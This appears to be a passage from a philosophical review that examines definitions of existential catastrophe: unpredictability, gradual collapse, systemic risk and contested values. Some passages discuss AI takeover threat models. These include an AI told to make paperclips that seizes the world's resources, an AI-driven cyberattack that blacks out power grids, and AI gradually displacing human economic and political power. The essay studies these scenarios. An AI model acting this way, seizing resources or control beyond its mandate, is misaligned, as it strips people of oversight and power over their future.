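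Dickens takes another possible explanation for the trend from an interview with Toby Ord. Asteroids might also have seemed a likely cause of extinction if people had known nothing of their history. We lowered our estimate of the risk because humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries without a fatal impact. We have no such record for new technologies, so we may overestimate the risk from each one at first and lower the estimate later. Dickens doesn't find this very convincing, because civilisation now has powers it never had before and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Both explanations could be partly true.

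There is also some doubt about how many dangers are unknown. In a comment on the essay, Stefan Schubert suggested that broad categories such as AI might already cover most dangers, in which case the undiscovered ones would mainly be new ways for familiar technologies to go wrong.

Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, calls these dangers "monsters" and distinguishes them by who is ignorant of them. A man who never watches the news may drive into a hurricane that everyone else knew was coming. People who welcomed the car as a solution to horse manure in the streets could not have known that it would warm the climate, because the science didn't exist yet. Some dangers may be beyond human understanding, as the atomic bomb was beyond the understanding of a dog in Hiroshima. Torres thinks this last possibility should make us more pessimistic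 about our survival, whatever we believed before.

That conclusion seems premature, because limits on our understanding may hide reasons for safety as well as reasons for fear. Torres also doesn't say how much more pessimistic we should be. The man in the car didn't foresee the hurricane, which was no threat to humanity's survival, so the example also shows that unknown dangers and existential risks are different categories.

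The same is true of unimagined harms from AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods of risk analysis fail for the most advanced AI because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. This is harder than the situation the economist Frank Knight described, in which people can list the outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Testing a new drug is easier than either, because doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it.

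They divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. They propose moving events out of the first group by having one team write detailed scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

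Carpenter and colleagues think that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. One can always complete a list by adding "something else", as Bostrom did, but there is little to base that entry's probability on except how often people have been surprised before.

In any case, a definition that required a danger to be unimagined would be self-defeating, because naming a danger would remove it from the category. Engineered diseases and hostile AI would no longer be existential risks, and only "something unforeseen" would remain from Bostrom's four lists.

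### The case for including it

The best argument for including unpredictability in the definition is that it would help us group dangers by the treatment they need, which depends largely on how well we can predict them. An insurer with decades of records on house fires can set a premium, see whether it covers the claims, and adjust it. Nobody could manage a virus that might kill everyone this way, so one could say that existential risks are special because the normal ways of managing risk don't work for them.

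Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, who study how governments manage risk, developed a classification along these lines. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) matches six classes of risk, named after figures from Greek myth, to strategies for handling them. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?* summarises these strategies. In the Damocles class, the probabilities are well known, so people can weigh the damage against its likelihood. In the Cyclops class, the probabilities are poorly defined, which makes precaution more appropriate. In the Pythia and Pandora classes, both the probability and the damage are very uncertain, which may justify acting "just in case".

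In his work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason to worry about what we don't know. He argued that when we have little evidence about the worst outcomes, their probability may fall more slowly than the damage rises. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Suppose disasters with ten times as many deaths are only five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size then doubles the expected number of deaths, so the largest disasters matter most. If they were a hundred times as rare, each increase would reduce the expected deaths to a tenth, and we could safely concentrate on the smaller disasters. With few past cases, we may not know which situation we are in.

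Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about uncertainty, makes a related argument about ruin, meaning a loss that nobody can recover from. People can average their gains and losses over many bets only if they survive each one. Even a small chance of ruin is therefore unacceptable if they take it repeatedly. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and within five centuries it is over 99%.

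These arguments support precaution, but they don't show that unpredictability defines existential risk. The last calculation uses a known probability of exactly 1%, and the danger is that ruin is permanent. Likewise, Bostrom's point about trial and error would hold even if we could predict existential risks perfectly. A Russian roulette player knows the odds are one in six but still can't learn from a fatal mistake.

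Weitzman's argument depends on ignorance, but also on how bad the most extreme outcomes would be. If the worst possible outcome were a bad recession, the same uncertainty would be much less alarming.

Klinke and Renn's classes group existential risks with other dangers. An asteroid whose orbit astronomers have plotted would belong in the Damocles class, along with any local danger whose probability engineers know well. A new virus of unknown deadliness might belong in the Pythia class, whether it threatened a herd of cattle or all of humanity. So we could use the classes to choose how to manage a risk we already know is existential, but not to identify which risks are existential.

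### The asteroid and the market crash

Two simple cases are enough to show that unpredictability and existential risk come apart.

| | Fairly predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential** | a huge asteroid on a computed course | an engineered virus that kills everyone |
| **Not existential** | next winter's influenza | a sudden market crash |

Suppose astronomers find an enormous asteroid on course to hit the Earth in thirty years. They can calculate its path from its position and speed, using the theory of gravity. As they collect more observations, they can predict the date of impact with near certainty, as they do for eclipses. If nobody can stop the asteroid, the impact will be an existential catastrophe even though it was predictable.

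Predicting an asteroid impact would not guarantee that we could prevent it. Bostrom thought in 2002 that we would have a good chance of diverting an approaching body with a nuclear bomb if we saw it in time, but the asteroid might be too large to divert, or governments might fail to cooperate. He also noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

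Another reply is that we could predict the impact but not its effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers disagree about the effects of even a ten-kilometre asteroid, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, because some think groups of people would survive. But we can answer this reply by imagining a larger asteroid, since one big enough to melt the planet's surface would certainly kill everyone.

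Finally, the ordinary meaning of "risk" doesn't make unpredictability a distinguishing feature of existential risks. The word does suggest that the outcome is still open, so one could reply that something certain to happen is not a "risk" at all. But the same is true of any other risk, such as the risk of missing a train.

Adding unpredictability to the definition would also make an asteroid's classification depend on whether astronomers had found it. Two identical asteroids on the same course could fall into different categories because only one had been detected, and better telescopes would remove asteroids from the category without making anyone safer.

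The market crash shows that an event can be unpredictable without being an existential catastrophe. The crisis that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers, one of Casti's unpredictable triggers, did great harm worldwide, but the world economy recovered. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes even major global recessions as endurable. A more surprising crash that did the same harm would still not be an existential catastrophe.

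A market crash could conceivably lead to a war that destroys civilisation. Under some definitions, the crash might then count as an existential catastrophe, much like Greaves's example of helping a stranger across the road. It would count because of what it led to, and would still count if economists had forecast its exact date.

### Common but not essential

The weaker claim, that existential risks are typically unpredictable, is much easier to defend. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that research on human extinction always faces at least one of three obstacles to giving a robust probability: the event may be extremely rare, unprecedented, or the result of several interacting dangers. He says we have no comparable extinctions to learn from and "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

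Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. Rare events leave some evidence, such as craters, and people can check a theory of large impacts against the number of small ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that the chance of extinction from natural threats, for which there is more robust data, is extremely low. He cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived, that this chance is below 1 in 870,000 in any given year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. Another researcher cautions that this record is a poor guide to how modern civilisation, with its particular weaknesses, would cope with the same threats. The risk from dangers of our own making is far more uncertain.

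The most likely existential risks should also be hard to predict. Any danger that often wiped out species like ours would probably have killed us already. So if an existential catastrophe is at all likely this century, it will probably come from something new, and a new danger has no record we can use to estimate its probability. Unpredictability and existential risk therefore tend to go together because of our history, not by definition. If researchers learned to measure the dangers of engineered viruses as well as they now measure those of asteroids, the viruses would be easier to predict but could still kill everyone.

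Bostrom's list of what makes existential risks special fits this weaker claim. It includes the difficulty of estimating their probability, along with the size of the harm, the need for international action, and how little attention the subject had received. Neglect does not belong in the definition, because an existential risk would still be one if governments began to take it seriously.

Funders still need to consider unpredictability even if the definition leaves it out. Bostrom worried in 2013 that new research money would go mostly to minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, while larger and more speculative risks received little. A definition that required unpredictability would cause the opposite mistake, because asteroid surveys would no longer count as work on existential risk.

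## Must an existential catastrophe be a single sudden event?

An existential catastrophe can be gradual. Bostrom defines it by what humanity loses, not how fast, and his 2002 paper already included gradual ones. But most of the standard examples are sudden, and several writers think this has led researchers to neglect slower dangers. These writers classify risks by how they come about, which scope and severity don't specify.

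### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, and suddenness is part of the definition of only one of them:

- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into the posthuman society that Bostrom hoped for.
- In a shriek, some form of posthuman society arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because one regime or one enhanced mind has taken control.
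- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then loses almost everything we value, "gradually but irrevocably".

Evolution could cause a whimper. If our descendants race to settle space, those who spend all their resources on sending out more probes will spread fastest, and eventually nobody may be left who spends resources on anything else. Bostrom also counts conquest by hostile aliens as a whimper, but only because he imagines that our civilisation would by then be so large that conquering it would take a long time.

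A crunch need not involve any event, since the technology for a posthuman society might simply prove too difficult to develop.

Bostrom thought the evolutionary whimper already mattered, because choices we make soon might lead to it. Once a race to colonise space began, it might be impossible to stop. A catastrophe that unfolds slowly can therefore become inevitable quickly. If people could foresee how the race would end, most of the future's expected value would disappear when it started, long before anyone was worse off.

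Ord has a stricter account, on which he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes this passage in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive event need not look dramatic, so the start of the space race could qualify. But Ord's account excludes losses that build up through many events, none of them decisive.

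It seems a mistake to require an existential catastrophe to be a single event. Suppose fifty unexpected setbacks each destroy 5% of the remaining expected value. About 8% of the original value (0.95⁵⁰) would then be left. No single setback comes near even the 50% threshold that Greaves considered reasonable, but together they exceed the 90% threshold. It would be odd to say that humanity had lost nearly everything without an existential catastrophe.

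### Outcomes and the routes to them

Scope and severity describe an outcome, so a permanently ruined world belongs in the same box on Bostrom's chart whether the ruin took an afternoon or a thousand years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly analyzes the attributes of a risk separately from the steps by which it causes harm.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, accept Bostrom's account of the outcome we should avoid. They object that researchers have mostly looked for single events that would lead to it directly. To describe other routes, they borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

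existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, or "what kills us". Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes us more likely to succumb, or "how we die". Exposure is the contact between the two. A major earthquake is a hazard, for example, but it is a risk to a city only if the buildings could collapse (vulnerability) and the city lies in an earthquake zone (exposure). Nobody can put numbers into this formula, because the three factors have no agreed units. But since the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them reduces the risk.

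Some vulnerabilities come with being human, such as our constant need for food and air. Others exist because people have failed to build something, such as a defence against asteroids, or have built something carelessly. Centralised, uniform electricity grids could fail together in a solar storm, and a world that grows the same few staple crops is vulnerable to a single crop disease. Governments maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. Nuclear forces ready to launch on warning are more prone to accidents, but the theorist Kenneth Boulding observed that weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anyone.

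For a few hazards, the other two factors hardly matter. If a physics experiment made empty space unstable, good government would not help. Liu and colleagues argue that, at the other extreme, a minor hazard could destroy a civilisation that was vulnerable enough. They accept that something still has to set off the collapse, but it might be too small for anyone to notice.

A "boring apocalypse" might build up over decades in which nothing seems wrong and then finish quickly, so "boring" describes the build-up better than the end. Liu and colleagues quote the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares civilisations to a sandcastle that looks stable until one more grain makes it collapse.

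In practice, it can be hard to tell exposure from vulnerability. Liu and colleagues class shared infrastructure such as the internet as exposure, because it creates new points of contact with hazards. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) class the air route network as vulnerability, because it can turn a local outbreak into a pandemic. The disagreement matters little, since both groups argue that a hazard's effect depends on the society it strikes.

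### When food and power depend on each other

A simple model shows how a moderate shock could become fatal. Imagine that a solar storm cuts the world's electricity supply by 10%. Farms and factories need electricity to produce and store food, and power stations need workers who have enough to eat. Suppose that losing 1% of the power supply costs k% of the food supply, and that losing 1% of the food supply costs another k% of the power supply. The first 10% loss of power then causes a further loss of 10k²%, which causes another of 10k⁴%, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total loss of power is

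10% × (1 + k² + k⁴ + …) = 10% / (1 − k²)

| Strength of dependence (k) | Total loss of power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 1.1 | everything |

When k is 1.1, each loss is 21% larger than the one before, and after five rounds there is no power left. The three cases have the same storm and differ only in vulnerability. Real systems are less regular than the model, because people ration food, repair power lines and find substitutes. Still, the model shows how a small increase in dependence could turn a survivable shock into a collapse.

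Arnscheidt and colleagues describe several trends that could strengthen such dependence. A few species of grain, a few companies and a few countries dominate the world's food production, and most people now rely on industrial farming to survive. When food prices jump, governments often restrict trade, which usually raises prices further. Closer connections also help, because a region with a bad harvest can buy food from elsewhere. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, which makes each ladder much less likely to fall but means that if they do fall, they all fall at once.

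Even a collapse that killed billions would not be existential if the survivors could recover. Some regions would probably cope better than others. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different places would withstand global disasters, found Australia resilient to the widest range of them, although even Australia would need trade and international cooperation. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause human extinction.

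Recovery is also uncertain. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that people who adopt more complex technology often lose the equipment and knowledge that older methods required, so survivors might be unable to return to an earlier way of life. Arnscheidt's group calls such a problem a "latent risk" when it becomes active only in certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe. Bostrom's worry about coal and oil is an example, since using up the easily reached deposits might matter far more to survivors trying to rebuild than it does to us.

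### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) divides the route to extinction into three stages. A disaster must start, grow until it is global, and then reach everyone. Humanity's defences at these stages are prevention, response and resilience, respectively.

One of their examples is a terrorist group releasing an engineered virus. They call its origin malicious because a small group intends the harm. If the same virus had escaped from a laboratory, its origin would be an accident, and better safety procedures might have prevented the escape.

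When a pandemic begins, only a few people are ill, so health authorities can still respond. The virus spreads from person to person in many small steps, which makes it a "cascading" risk. A long incubation period would help it spread before anyone noticed. Delay is dangerous because an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every four days, a twelve-day delay means eight times as many cases.

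A virus must reach even submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples to cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a "vector" risk because people carry the virus wherever they go. A poison that spread through the whole atmosphere would not need carriers.

The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, then p is 0.02%. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing proportional reductions. Here, reducing e by half a percentage point does as much good as reducing c by five.

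The stages can happen at different speeds. A large asteroid does worldwide damage at once, leaving no time to respond while the disaster is still small. Other dangers start slowly, as when people burned fossil fuels for decades before realising that this was changing the climate. The last stage can also be slow, even when it ends in extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild, and might die out centuries later in some other disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

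The scheme deliberately covers only extinction, so it doesn't apply to a permanent tyranny that leaves plenty of people alive.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between sudden and gradual ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A familiar example is an AI told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make as many as it can. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually make society less resilient, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

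Kasirzadeh's main scenario is "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

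The blackout is as sudden as any bang. The scenario is accumulative because a society with healthy institutions might have survived the same attack.

Climate change also combines slow and sudden processes. Each emission of greenhouse gas is minor, as Kasirzadeh notes, but the total can cross a threshold beyond which the damage causes further damage. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) gives melting ice, thawing permafrost and dying forests as examples of this feedback, and reports that coral reefs have already passed their tipping point.

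Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Society survived COVID-19 even though it spread worldwide. To show that the perfect storm would be an existential catastrophe, Kasirzadeh would need to explain why people could not rebuild afterwards.

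### Causes and instances

One might also object that manipulation, unemployment and surveillance are possible causes of an existential catastrophe, not existential risks themselves. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), which supports the accumulative view, describes them as possible causes. It argues that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could lead to "catastrophic transitions".

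Part of the disagreement is about the word "risk". Kasirzadeh distinguishes four common meanings: an unwanted event that may happen, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Smoking is a health risk in the second sense. Mass unemployment could be an existential risk in the same sense if it helped to cause a collapse. But on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the existential risk is the chance of the collapse, which unemployment would only raise.

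Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call such conditions "risk factors", which weaken our defences without necessarily threatening extinction themselves. A regional war might be one, because it makes governments less willing to cooperate. They give a smaller example from the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway, and two of them collided. The crowding contributed to the crash but was not itself a crash.

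The objection is therefore right about individual harms, since nearly any social problem might contribute to a collapse, and calling each one an existential risk would make the category almost useless. But it is less convincing about the harms taken together. Under the expected-value test, anything that makes ruin likely enough is already an existential catastrophe, so the accumulated harms could count as one even before the blackout.

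In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a case that avoids the objection because the gradual change is itself the loss. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI could do almost all work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to employ people, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. People might try to protect their place in the economy through politics, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

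In the milder version, people stay rich but lose control over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe, and count even the milder version as an enormous loss of human potential. Neither version requires a sudden event. The loss might not be permanent, but if it were, Bostrom's definition could cover it without change.

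### Systemic risk

Slow, interconnected dangers are also described as "systemic risk", a term from finance. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which also applies the idea to other systems, the term in finance means the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused. Many banks made decisions that were reasonable for each of them but together endangered the whole system.

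Systemic and existential risks share several features. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and found that they emphasise large scale, possible irreversibility and effects that are hard to predict. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers, adds that systemic risks usually build up over time and often have no single source.

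Even so, Hanger-Kopp and Handmer caution in *The need for a new narrative* that systemic and existential risks are "not necessarily the same". The main difference is that "systemic" describes how a danger arises and spreads, while "existential" describes how much humanity could lose. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, it disrupted trade far beyond Egypt and cost billions of dollars, but it did not threaten humanity's future. A large enough asteroid would be an existential risk however well people had organised their society.

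The two subjects have also developed separately. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says on its web page *global systemic risk* that research on systemic risk rarely considers the worst outcomes, and that research on global catastrophes has made little use of systemic risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues, several of whom work at the centre, try to connect the two. They extend the older picture, in which hazards strike society from outside, to include the many hazards that society produces itself, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. They also add "amplification", the process in which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact, as in the model of food and power.

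They nevertheless avoid the term "existential risk", because applying it means judging how bad various outcomes would be compared with human extinction. They write instead about extinction, global catastrophe and collapse. They suggest the death of a tenth of the population as a rough guide to what counts as a global catastrophe, and they use "collapse" to mean that the global system can no longer keep most people alive.

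## Does the definition depend on contested values?

Any definition of existential catastrophe that covers more than extinction depends on a judgment about which futures are good, and people disagree about that. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" for this reason. Others keep the term but argue about whose values it should reflect.

Suppose everyone on Earth agrees to stop developing new technology and makes the decision permanent, but keeps the existing medicine, farms and power stations. Eight billion people at a time live healthy, free and contented lives until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. Under the definitions in Bostrom's 2013 paper, this is permanent stagnation and so an existential catastrophe, but many people would call it a success. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* uses a similar paradise as an objection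 to the view that we should give great weight to the far future.

### Cremer and Kemp's argument

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, contains the fullest criticism of the definition's values. When it first appeared in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field.

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in going beyond our present biological limits. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Not every author in the field accepts all three beliefs,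 but together these beliefs make a technologically advanced future look enormously valuable.

Bostrom classifies existential risks by how humanity could fall short of such a future. All four of his classes refer to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as it could ever have. Humanity can die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it, reach it in a badly flawed way, or reach it and then ruin its prospects.

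Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people share this standard. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This evidence is thin, since neither survey asked the general public what it wants from the future. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unpopular theory may still be true. But they argue that a field that speaks for all of humanity takes a risk by relying on just one outlook when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

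Ord's definition and the expected-value one don't mention technology, so in principle anyone could apply them using their own values. Cremer and Kemp reply that, in practice, authors use techno-utopian ones. Ord, for example, counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom, virtue or equality might not. Cremer and Kemp see one advantage in Bostrom's version, which is that readers can at least tell what they disagree with.

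Cremer and Kemp also see a problem with Ord's recommendation that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. We can't tell whether our potential is safe until we have some idea of what it is. They accept that this matters little for an asteroid, which would destroy almost every future that anyone might want. It matters much more for a ban on new technology, which might either endanger our potential or protect it.

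### Which remedies look acceptable

If permanently giving up technology counts as an existential catastrophe, then giving it up cannot be a way to prevent one. Bostrom made this point in 2002, when he wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil" because of how he had defined it. Cremer and Kemp describe this as a trap. The field estimates that most of the danger comes from new technologies, but under this definition a world that stopped developing them would also have suffered an existential disaster.

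Cremer and Kemp think this helps explain why researchers tend to recommend developing protective technologies first and seldom recommend bans. Ord, for instance, considers AI the largest existential risk, but his policy recommendations favour research on safe AI over delaying or stopping AI development. Cremer and Kemp argue that bans can work, citing a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

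The definition is more compatible with bans than this suggests, because only a permanent end to progress counts as stagnation. In 2013, Bostrom described a delay of "even several million years" as brief compared with the future he had in mind. He could therefore accept a ban lasting a hundred thousand years if people could lift it afterwards. If researchers neglect bans, it is more likely because they expect bans to fail, a belief that Cremer and Kemp also criticise.

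Their worry about drastic remedies is harder to answer. When the whole future is at stake, almost any measure can seem justified. Bostrom has suggested that some future inventions might be so dangerous that everyone would have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. In 2013 he had warned that such close monitoring would create new existential risks, and that alarm about speculative dangers could strengthen oppressive security agencies. People who weigh freedom and safety differently will disagree about when the danger justifies the tags. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge such proposals, since citizens would have to live with the results.

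### How the definition changed with the people using it

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the history of the field up to 2020 into three "waves". Earlier scientists who warned of global disaster mostly meant extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In 1955, for example, a manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

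Bostrom, a transhumanist, began the first wave in 2002 by extending the concern to any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Its members were not generally committed to transhumanism but relied heavily on expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord used in 2015 to define existential catastrophe. Their definition could accommodate any view of what is valuable. It also made it easier to ask how much suffering a technologically advanced future would contain.

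In the third wave, researchers with more varied moral views joined from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. They often use looser definitions, or simply name the outcome they mean. Adrian Currie, for example, describes an existential risk as basically a threat to something's existence.

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whom Beard and Torres place in this wave, thinks human extinction would be bad because of what living people would suffer as it happened, not because of the future lives that would be lost. This view removes Parfit's reason for thinking that a war that kills everyone would be so much worse than one that kills 99% of people. Kuhlemann therefore wants the field to pay more attention to slow problems such as soil erosion and freshwater shortages.

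Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not separate schools and that the later ones did not replace the earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt, for instance, helped write both the second wave's definition and the three-layer scheme of defences that Beard and Torres discuss under the third. The history suggests that people's values influenced their definitions, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had a logical reason for theirs, the case of a tyranny that people unexpectedly escape.

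### What "existential" leaves out

Some scholars in the humanities object that the field has ignored the philosophical history of the word "existential". In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods say they found no discussion of the word's meaning in the field. For existential philosophers such as Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir, human existence is the life of someone who has a body, cares about things, depends on other people and will die. Nothing guarantees that such a life will have meaning, so people have to make sense of it themselves. Schuster and Woods think Bostrom wants technology to remove this precariousness and would therefore "de-existentialize the human".

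The theorist Claire Colebrook charges that Bostrom treats intelligence as the highest value. The charge doesn't fit his 2013 paper well. Bostrom writes there that intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient, and he counts a rich civilisation of unconscious machines as a failure.

The complaint about the word matters less than the value behind it, because a technical term need not keep its older philosophical meaning. Someone who thinks that mortality and dependence on others give life its meaning might regard the change from humans to posthumans as a catastrophe, whereas Bostrom thinks that permanently preventing any such change might be one.

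### Can a definition do without values?

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. "Extinction ethics" would cover how good or bad human extinction would be, and "existential ethics" would cover which forms of society are good or bad. The other two, the study of catastrophic risks and the study of extinction risks, would cover the causes and probabilities of these events. Scientists could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is. The division might also stop the media from misreporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, as they have done repeatedly.

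The proposal makes value judgments easier to see but doesn't eliminate them. Researchers still have to decide whose extinction to study. Cremer and Kemp prefer to focus on *Homo sapiens*, while Bostrom includes our descendants, however different they become. Researchers also have to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, and whether a remedy would do more harm than good. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and call the field "inseparable from a moral inquiry". As a first step in existential ethics, they suggest identifying dystopias that are bad under most theories of value. This is a sensible start, but it means counting some futures as bad even though people survive in them.

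Bostrom had already conceded that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but deciding whether a particular country is one may require a value judgment. He thinks his definitions of extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, and that only the other two classes require such judgments.

The definition's criteria don't depend on contested values, but the reasons for choosing them do. Whether a contented world ever reaches technological maturity is a question of fact. Bostrom counts failure to reach it as a catastrophe because mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, which matters only if creating such lives is valuable.

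Bostrom also argues that people don't have to be utilitarians to care about existential risk. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes building a more just society, seeking knowledge and raising children who will have children of their own. Others might feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or believe that God would not want us to destroy his creation. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't show that people with different moral views want the same long-term future, a point Cremer and Kemp make about similar arguments. The contented world would keep much of what Adams values, though its people might eventually run out of things they could learn without new instruments.

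Bostrom's best argument against the contented world is that we may be wrong about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we understand the question better. A permanent ban would prevent us from acting on what we learned. This argument doesn't assume that transhumanism is true. But it applies to every irreversible choice, so it is also a reason not to rush to replace humans with posthumans.

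Greaves considers whether a purely descriptive definition would be better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that it might have advantages, and she discusses two possible ones. Scientists who prefer not to discuss values might find it easier to use, and it might help people who disagree about values talk to each other.

Greaves doubts that either reason is good enough. Scientists can study particular events, such as a lock-in caused by AI, without using the general concept, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend. And with an evaluative definition, people agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. A descriptive definition would only move the disagreement to how bad those events are. She doesn't think either situation is clearly better for discussion.

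The only purely descriptive definitions she knows of are based on premature extinction, and she considers them too narrow. Judgments about how bad extinction would be also depend on contested values. Some people see no value in creating happy people who would otherwise never exist, some give much more weight to preventing suffering than to increasing happiness, and some think humans do other animals more harm than good. These people might not regard extinction as very bad, or as bad at all, but many of them would still want to count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

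### The cost of each choice

If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the contented world doesn't qualify while people are still living happily in it. But neither does a world where a cruel regime imposes the same ban and keeps everyone miserable for a billion years. To treat the two worlds differently, a definition must depend on how well people live.

The word "premature" is also a problem. Bostrom counts any extinction before technological maturity as premature, so on his view the contented people would die out prematurely even if they lasted a billion years without reaching it.

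If we use technological maturity as the standard, both worlds count, and the contented one belongs to the same category as nuclear extinction, whose members Bostrom describes as "of comparable seriousness". A mature civilisation also doesn't have to use advanced technologies, as long as it could easily develop and deploy them. Oddly, this means two peoples could live in exactly the same way, yet only one would count as stagnant, because the other could have advanced technology whenever it wanted. Bostrom might still call the second people's future a flawed realisation, but that would require a value judgment.

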